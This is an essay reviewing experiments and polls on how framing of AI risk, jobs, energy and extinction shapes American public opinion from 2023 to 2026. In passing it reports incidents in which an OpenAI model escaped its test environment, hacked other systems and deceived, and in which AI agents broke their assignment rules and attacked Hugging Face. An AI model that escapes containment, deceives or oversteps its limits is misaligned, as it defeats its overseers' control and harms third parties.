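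The evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a popular subject, and that foundations kept funding organisations that work on current harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But attention to every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT. If a newspaper went from 100 stories about AI a year to 300, and from 60 stories about present harms to 120, its coverage of present harms would double while their share of its AI stories fell from 60% to 40%. Whether extinction stories caused that fall would depend on what the paper would have printed without them, which can't be determined from search trends or lists of grants.

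## 2025 and 2026: messages about jobs, energy and other specific effects

Palm and colleagues' articles each covered several effects of AI. Other researchers have since published tests of messages about a single effect, such as its electricity use or its effect on jobs, and a few have also varied who delivers the message. The results matter to campaigners, some of whom now think they should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

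### Help or harm to the environment

Brodeur and colleagues recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific in 2025 and gave most of them either a hopeful or a fearful paragraph about AI and the environment. Those given the hopeful paragraph read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Those given the fearful one read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. A control group read nothing.

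Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The hopeful paragraph raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the fearful one lowered it by 29.4. For the question about AI's effect on humanity, the published p-value implies a standard deviation of roughly 54 points. If the environment ratings were about as spread out, the effects were about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations.

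That is a large change for one paragraph, but the question closely matched what people had just read. Effects on broader opinions were much smaller. The fearful paragraph lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points (an effect size of about 0.2) and raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points (about 0.1). The hopeful paragraph lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points. Brodeur and colleagues count this as an effect in their summary, but it missed the usual 5% significance threshold even when tested only for change in the predicted direction. It is therefore compatible with Palm and colleagues' finding that hopeful news left demand for regulation unchanged.

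The hopeful paragraph sometimes had the larger effect. It raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the fearful one lowered it by 6.3. Readers of the hopeful paragraph also leaned more toward AI-enabled thermostats, and the fearful one did not turn readers against them. But readers of the fearful paragraph expected to use chatbots less in future, while the hopeful one did not change readers' plans. The hopeful paragraph was about buildings and the fearful one mentioned ChatGPT, so each mostly had its largest effects on its own subject. However, readers of the hopeful paragraph also became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

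Half of each paragraph's readers saw it credited to scientists and half to a news article, but the source made almost no difference. The hopeful paragraph raised expectations for the environment by 20.4 points when credited to scientists and 20.7 when credited to a news article. The fearful paragraph lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source made a detectable difference to only one outcome, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, and with so many tests, one such result could easily be chance.

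This was a weak test of messengers, though, because the versions differed by only a few words and a link, and the news article itself reported scientific work. No politician, company or campaigner appeared as a source. Scientists may also have less authority on AI than on other subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and worried most about unintended consequences.

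### A politician's statement about jobs

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested messages about work on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different statement on automation and AI by an invented politician, and a fourth read none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so they probably read it more carefully than most voters read a speech.

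In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimist statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimist statement lowered it by 2.6 (effect sizes of about 0.14 and 0.05). Fear again had the larger effect, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the optimistic politician had promised government help for AI. A reader could agree completely with that statement and still want politicians to intervene.

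The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. Unlike the paired sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, its two sides did not cancel each other out, perhaps because the politician ended by proposing action on both.

Support for intervention did not consistently carry over to particular policies. All three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. The choice of statement made more difference to support for narrower measures. Readers of the pessimist statement were more supportive of taxing robots than readers of the optimist one, while the optimist and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by just over 3 points.

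The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimist statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimist statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic. One would expect this if each statement raised points its readers had not already been considering.

Battiston and colleagues then offered participants a choice of three petitions on the website Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The optimist statement lowered willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced statement by 3.5. The pessimist statement, which was about lost jobs, made people want more from government but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements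 people had read.

This is one of the few framing experiments on AI with a follow-up. About two months later, 2,991 participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed measurably in their demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With about 750 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 5 points, so an effect of 2 or 3 points could have remained undetected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also drawn people's attention in the meantime, as other news usually does between a message and a vote.

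### Trust, scientific agreement and explanations of AI

In Germany, framing also affected trust in AI. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people read a news-style article that stressed either AI's risks or its progress. The progress version produced more trust, and wording that made AI sound like a machine rather than a person raised trust further. When another 868 people talked to a chatbot instead, the progress frame had only an indirect effect, by reducing fear. Less fearful people rated AI more favourably. Silva Luna and colleagues describe the effects as modest.

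*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) also reports indirect effects, from two experiments based on the gateway belief model. In this model, telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of how many agree. That changes their other beliefs and feelings, which then change what they support. The consensus messages raised people's estimates of how many scientists agreed. People with higher estimates held more favourable beliefs and were more hopeful, and those people were more willing to support AI research and raise awareness of it.

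Researchers can randomly assign who reads about a consensus, but not who feels hopeful afterwards, so random assignment covers only the first step of such a chain. Hopeful people may support research for reasons unrelated to the message, which would make the chain look stronger than it is.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners against biased AI to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't conscious the way humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this explanation seemed to reassure people who had said AI might one day take over. It is almost the opposite of Monmouth's "computers being able to think for themselves", and the reactions to it give some support to the suspicion that Monmouth's wording encouraged pessimism.

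But only 36 people took part in the focus groups, and the Institute's survey experiments had no questions about extinction. Warnings about losing control of AI don't usually depend on machines being conscious, so the definition may reassure people without addressing those warnings.

FrameWorks Institute's survey experiments, on 7,867 Americans from opt-in panels, were mainly about bias. Compared with reading nothing, describing AI as an echo of society's biases produced a 1.8% rise in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, which was not statistically significant. Describing it as an echo of the interests of powerful people raised agreement by 6.5%. Explaining how people build and run AI produced a 4% to 6% drop in agreement that AI doesn't need humans. FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, so some of its significant results may be due to chance. The experiments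 ended in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, so participants had three years' less experience with chatbots than the people campaigners address now.

### The case against talking about extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, makes the fullest case for campaigning on nearby harms. Its four authors work in advocacy and communication: two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they object to making that danger the public message.

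The paper argues that politicians respond to issues voters rank highly, and that voters rank AI low, which leaves the decisions to officials and lobbyists. Years of publicity for extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. The paper's explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It argues that lost jobs and harm to children are easier to imagine, so a campaign about them would lead voters to rank AI higher, and the resulting pressure would bring laws that also reduce the catastrophic risks.

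The main evidence is a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used three messages on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but does not measure their effects. Suppose that 1% of people who see no message write to their representative, compared with 3% of those who see an extinction message and 4% of those who see one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it tripled the share of people who wrote. The messages might also produce no letters at all. The Seismic team did not have the control group or the count of people's actions needed to test mobilisation.

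The ranking also fits the theory less well than the paper suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, even though mass death is not a nearby harm. Each theme had only three messages, so results could depend heavily on wording, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The paper itself reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as in Seismic's own survey of five countries, where 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships.

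The team also points to online search interest in "AI regulation", which was close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. That is reasonable evidence that tragedies involving identifiable people attract attention. It doesn't show that a campaign could produce the same attention, or that the attention would help with extinction risk, which the survey evidence doesn't cover either. Parents alarmed by chatbots might win age limits and then lose interest, with no effect on whether companies can control their most powerful systems.

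Battiston and colleagues tested the claim about jobs more directly, because they had a control group. A politician's pessimistic statement about work raised demand for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. That statement was about the economy in general, though, and a message about the reader's own job might mobilise people.

### How people judge human extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found no reluctance to treat human extinction as a serious problem, though we would expect some if people recoiled from the thought of it. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7.

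They did find that people tend to think about the victims and not about the lost future. They asked 257 Britons to compare three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80% of humanity, or everyone. Of those who ranked these from best to worst in the expected order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. In another group, which first read a short reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, the share was 50%. In an American sample, the shares were 19% and 39%. So a few sentences can change how people judge extinction, which is evidence against the idea that much of the public can't engage with it.

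*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people don't regard human extinction as far-fetched. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce that chance. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when a different sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

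Coleman and colleagues then tried to persuade people to give preventing human extinction a higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This half then set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the control group. But the two groups gave preventing extinction almost the same priority over current problems (an effect size of 0.07, not significant). In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in weighing probabilities against consequences did not raise its priority either, but it lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

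Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but the results from their two control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (current problems) to +3 (extinction), one group averaged +0.54 and the other −0.68, a gap far larger than the effect of either intervention. The groups came from different samples and answered slightly different questions beforehand, so the gap may well reflect the wording.

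These studies support the conclusion of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* better than its explanation. People do rank extinction below hospitals and schools, but they readily say that it is bad, possible and preventable. They seem to treat it like many other grave problems that aren't immediately pressing. A survey can't completely rule out avoidance, though, since someone may answer a question about extinction and still scroll past an advertisement about it.

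People who choose to listen can also change their minds. Kestin and Soares found that an audience at Harvard raised its estimate of the risk from AI by an average of 6 percentage points after about an hour of talk and discussion. Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge of the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. But one of the two researchers was the speaker, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

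### Tests of real campaigns

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a public campaign about AI by either an AI company or a safety group. The safety groups have mostly published data on reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video it paid another creator to make. View counts don't show whether any viewer became more worried.

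In *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how their own views have changed, and some participants may have answered out of politeness. *Messages, frames and messengers* criticises the lack of an AI safety equivalent to Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns audience research into free, neutral advice on messages.

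Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a campaign message was developed. In July and August 2026 the firm played scripts to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who rated them moment by moment. The first safety script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which suggests that messengers can matter more than they did in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which, it says, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. People who had previously dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering then found it plausible.

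If that result holds up, adding a concrete example to an extinction frame may help more than replacing the frame. But Engagious gives no figures, had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. Its participants also supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a more frightening script may have had little room to increase support. They disbelieved many of the claims in a rival optimist script, such as miraculous gains in health and food production. However, Engagious wrote that script itself to represent the opposing side, and an AI company might have written a more convincing one.

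The table compares the frames these studies tested. "Points" means points on the scale given, or percentage points where the outcome is a share of people.

| Study | Frame | Sample | Outcome | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI helps the environment | 2,142 Americans | Expected effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI harms the environment | Same | Expected effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | −29.4 points |
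| Brodeur and colleagues | AI harms the environment | Same | Support for stricter regulation (−100 to 100) | +5.4 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimist, on jobs | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points; none detected after two months |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimist, on jobs | Same | Want politicians to intervene | +6.7 points; none detected after two months |
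| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimist, on jobs | Same | Willing to sign a petition | Not significant |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Progress instead of risk | 862 people in Germany | Trust in AI | Higher; described as modest |
| *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* | Scientists agree | Two experiments | Support for AI research | Indirect increase |
| FrameWorks Institute | AI echoes powerful interests | Part of a wave of 3,379 Americans | Agree that biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
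| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Six kinds of harm | 1,063 Americans | Most compelling message | Jobs first, extinction last; no control group |
| Schubert and colleagues | Reminder of humanity's long future | 406 Britons who gave the expected ranking | Find extinction uniquely bad | +27 points |
| Coleman and colleagues | Comparison with the death of a city | 1,000 Americans | Priority of preventing extinction | Effect size 0.07, not significant |

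## 2024 to 2026: how worry fell, rose and became a majority view

Battiston and colleagues could no longer detect the effect of a politician's statement two months after people read it. But outside experiments, people hear about AI every week for years, and only polls that repeat the same question can show how their opinions change. Our World in Data, which charts long-run trends, notes that comparable data on AI are rare and that most surveys measure opinion at a single moment.

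### Five repeated questions

Five American poll questions come closest to a usable record of how opinion changed. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race, and YouGov (2025) also tracks whether they expect AI's effects on society to be negative. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, most recently for McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March 2026, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and asked again in September.

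| Pollster | Answer | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (December 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
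| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024. The December low comes from a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs. The first poll had more than 20,000 respondents, so chance can't account for a drop that large. The recovery is less certain. Concern rose by 6 points from March to June 2025, but the margin of error on a change between two polls of the size YouGov used that year is nearly 6 points, because each poll has a margin of about 4.

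In September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. National concern was therefore probably higher than in 2023, unless moderates had become less concerned.

Gallup's figure also fell and then recovered, but Pew's hardly moved after 2023, possibly because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone whose fear and excitement both faded as chatbots became familiar could have given Pew the same answer as before but told YouGov they were less concerned.

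Within Pew's steady total, age groups also moved sharply in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good similarly rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Whether most people count as worried about AI depends partly on the answers a poll offers. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it does more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac doesn't offer that option, and its respondents shifted to a majority saying AI does more harm some time between April 2025 and March 2026. Pew has found a slim majority worried in every year since 2023 except 2025, when the figure was 50%.

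Most of the increase in these series came well before the warnings of September 2026. The share expecting negative effects on society rose by 13 points in the six months to June 2025 and was later 46% in YouGov (2026). In YouGov (2025), 54% felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned, and both figures were the same a year later. Stronger feelings may still have spread. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that anger about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026.

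### Questions that only look alike

Filling the gaps in these series with other polls produces apparent changes that never happened. In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Placed after June's 43%, that figure would suggest a ten-point rise in four months. Fear would then appear to halve by the following June, when about a quarter of registered voters in a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, thought extinction from AI likely. The repeated questions suggest no such swing. Thinking something likely is different from being concerned about it, and registered voters are not the same group as all adults.

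The two polls that would be most misleading to combine are both from 2026. Early that year, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim. YouGov's question also named no particular technology, and its 2023 polls suggested that naming a threat raises concern.

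Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results can't be combined into a single trend, even though both questions are about harm and good. From 2025 to 2026, Gallup's figure rose by 8 points and Quinnipiac's by 11. Comparing Gallup's 31% for 2025 with Quinnipiac's 55% for 2026 would wrongly suggest a rise of 24 points.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. The warnings that drew the most attention came in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. On 15 September, Brumfiel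 (2026) wrote in NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week.

Journalists were also covering an actual incident. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, complained of repeatedly hearing the same story about "swarms" of AI agents that had broken the rules of an assignment in order to complete it, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who found the extinction frame abstract in 2023 now had an example of software ignoring its instructions.

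The new warnings were also more complete frames because they included a remedy. The 2023 extinction statement had named only a danger, but now some of the same executives were asking for a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the warnings and continued to treat AI development as an economic and technological priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Americans were hearing opposing frames, and for Trump's supporters his dismissal was also a party cue.

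### What the September polls found

The first poll was Politico's, for which the research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, within days of Amodei's essay. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. Journalists added the first three groups together and rounded the total of 63% up to two-thirds. The first two groups alone make up 37%.

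Some of the 17% may have answered carelessly, since careless answers in online polls inflate extreme opinions the most. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Careless answers are less likely to explain these results, because Quinnipiac's interviewers telephone randomly chosen numbers.

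When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. A frame that warns of extinction through loss of control over AI covers only the second danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

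The three polls' results seem to conflict on what should happen next. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause its development, while 31% wanted development to continue for the benefits. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

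The answer options explain much of the difference between the two polls. Politico's respondents had to choose between a pause and carrying on, so people who wanted something in between probably split between the two. Quinnipiac also offered a slower pace, and only 30% chose to stop, even though its version of stopping was conditional and so should have been easier to accept. A pause had plurality support only in Politico's poll, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported going slower in some form.

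When the company leaders called for a slowdown in September, they moved toward a position that most of the public already held. In May, YouGov (2026) had found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders, while 24% had some or a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warned about AI killing humanity believed what they said, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls are right, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think these warnings are sincere. Holding both views is reasonable, because even a distrusted speaker is more believable when giving a warning that might cost them money than when making a promise that would earn them some.

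### Did the warnings change everyday judgements?

Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, which Quinnipiac called little changed. This comparison is the best available check on whether the warnings turned people against AI in general, because that share should have risen if they had.

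In Palm and colleagues' framing experiment, a fearful article lowered support for AI development, with an effect size of about 0.38. If the September warnings had moved everyone's view of AI by that much, the 55% would have risen to about 69%. Even a small effect of 0.2 would have raised it to about 63%.

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, then

margin for the change = √(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

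so the true change was probably somewhere between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Unless something else was improving people's opinions at the same time, that rules out a national effect as large as those in most of the experiments.

The warnings may still have affected fear of extinction. Someone can come to believe that AI may kill everyone in twenty years and still expect it to help with their emails this week. Similarly, in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph about the environment changed expectations about the environment far more than opinions of AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll of 18 to 21 September that asked how serious AI's risks are. Its findings fit the idea that the warnings changed beliefs about danger without changing expectations for daily life.

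Quinnipiac's 73% can't settle the matter, because its March release has no result for the question about survival. In March, 80% were already very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, including 38% who were very concerned, the same share that was very concerned about human survival in September. Perhaps many people were applying a concern they already had to whatever danger the interviewer named, as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents seemed to do in 2018.

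### Jobs, chatbots and data centres

Most of the rise came before September 2026, so it needs other explanations. Job fears are the strongest candidate. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

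In Pew's figures by age, the groups whose expectations about jobs worsened most also became the most concerned, as would be expected if job fears were driving concern.

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024 to 2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

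The four groups rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But four is a small number of groups, and something else could have changed both answers among the young. People who turn against AI for any reason may also become more pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

YouGov's polls of workers fit the explanation less well. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. By June 2025 only 31% did, although the share of Americans expecting negative effects on society had just risen by 13 points. In the spring of 2026 the share expecting fewer jobs was back up to 41%, but views of AI's effect on society had barely changed. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35% in July 2023 and 36% in 2026.

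Fear for one's own job therefore seems a poor explanation for the national trend. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share of employed people with that fear rose from 21% to 30%, but 69% still had little or no concern. A worsening job market for everyone, and for young people in particular, fits the evidence better.

Personal use is harder to interpret. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Opinion of AI became more negative over the same period, but frequent users tend to like it more. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one.

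People who like AI can still worry about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same share as in the whole population. Users may be more impressed by what AI can do, and so find both its promise and its danger easier to believe. Or people who already had strong views of AI may have been the first to try it. Either way, wider use alone should have improved opinion of AI's effect on society, so it probably didn't cause the decline.

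Data centres gave many people a local reason to dislike AI. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

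A higher electricity bill could easily lead someone to say that AI does more harm than good in their daily life, but it would not obviously make them fear extinction. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure on data centres, so it isn't clear whether opposition to them grew along with the share reporting more harm than good or was already high.

Reported incidents have the same problem as the leaders' warnings. Stories about rogue agents were prominent in September, but the harm figure was no higher than in March. The stories might have made the extinction frame more believable, as a real incident did when Engagious added one to its script. But the incident, the resignation and Amodei's essay all received heavy coverage at the same time, so we can't separate their effects using national polls.

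### Why a trend cannot isolate a framing effect

A trend compares the same public at two dates, so unlike a survey experiment, it includes the effects of everything that happened in between. Quinnipiac recorded a 2-point fall in the share expecting harm, which is what it would have found if, for example, the September warnings had raised that share by 4 points while useful new products lowered it by 6.

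A trend in national opinion also depends on both how strongly a message affects people and how many people it reaches. Suppose the warnings were as powerful as Palm and colleagues' fearful article, and moved 14 in every 100 people who paid attention from expecting good to expecting harm. If only a fifth of the public paid attention, the national figure would rise by less than 3 points, which two polls of Quinnipiac's size would probably miss. The flat result is therefore strong evidence that the warnings did not have a large effect on everyone, but only weak evidence that they did not have one on a minority.

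Rising public worry might also lead to more alarming messages, because company leaders and politicians see the polls. Before Amodei called for a slowdown, YouGov had found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast.

Interviewing the same people twice can remove some of the uncertainty. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a probability panel the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. About nine in ten respondents in the second round had also taken part in the first. This design can show which individuals changed their minds, including changes that cancel out in a national total. It can't show why they changed, because the warnings people heard were not randomly assigned.

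### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

Despite public fear of AI, it was not a leading political issue by the summer of 2026. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, run from 29 May to 3 June, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. At least three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely therefore considered two other issues more important.

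That is still higher than the figure AI Impacts reported for 2023, which was under 1%. Part of the difference comes from the question, since the 2023 figure counted only people who named AI as the single most important issue, but some of the rise may be real.

Voters in The Argument's poll opposed a government ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. This suggests that the issue could become more salient as people see the effects of AI in more workplaces.

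It could also grow suddenly. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but the extent of the damage to Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the court had done so. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that voters would likewise not treat AI as urgent until there was a crisis.

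The September warnings came three months after this poll and may have raised AI's rank, but they were still about something that might happen. Oliver, writing from London that month, believed the experts who said AI might destroy humanity, and noticed that the people around him were reading books.

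## How the American party divide reversed

In the early research on politics and AI, conservatives and Republicans were the warier Americans. By September 2026, liberals and Democrats were, a change that national totals don't show. The new gap on some questions was wider than most framing experiments have produced. The old gap existed before party leaders had said much about AI, while the new one appeared after President Trump had made rapid AI development a priority. The polls partly support the explanation that Republicans followed Trump, but Democrats changed their minds too, and some of their change came too early for his second term to explain it.

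### Why conservatives were warier at first

Castelo and Ward reported five online studies in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They expected conservatives to be warier of AI because psychologists had found that conservatives react more strongly to threat and uncertainty.

In their first study, 400 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an opt-in marketplace for small online jobs, read a short introduction to AI. It warned that AI might take people's jobs or even decide to hurt humans. They then rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. The table shows how each rating varied with social conservatism, after adjusting for age, gender, education and income. A coefficient of −0.19 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative than average was 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable.

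| Use of AI | Perceived risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease and recommending treatment | +0.14 | −0.13 |
| Driving a car | +0.22 | −0.19 |
| AI in general | +0.08 (not significant) | −0.15 |

These links are weak, with conservatism alone explaining about 4% of the variation in comfort with driverless cars and 1% for medical diagnosis. Among people who saw the same amount of risk, conservatives were no less comfortable than liberals with either use. We would expect this if conservatives disliked AI because it seemed risky to them, but also if people who already felt uneasy about AI called it risky to justify the feeling. Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their data can't rule out such alternatives.

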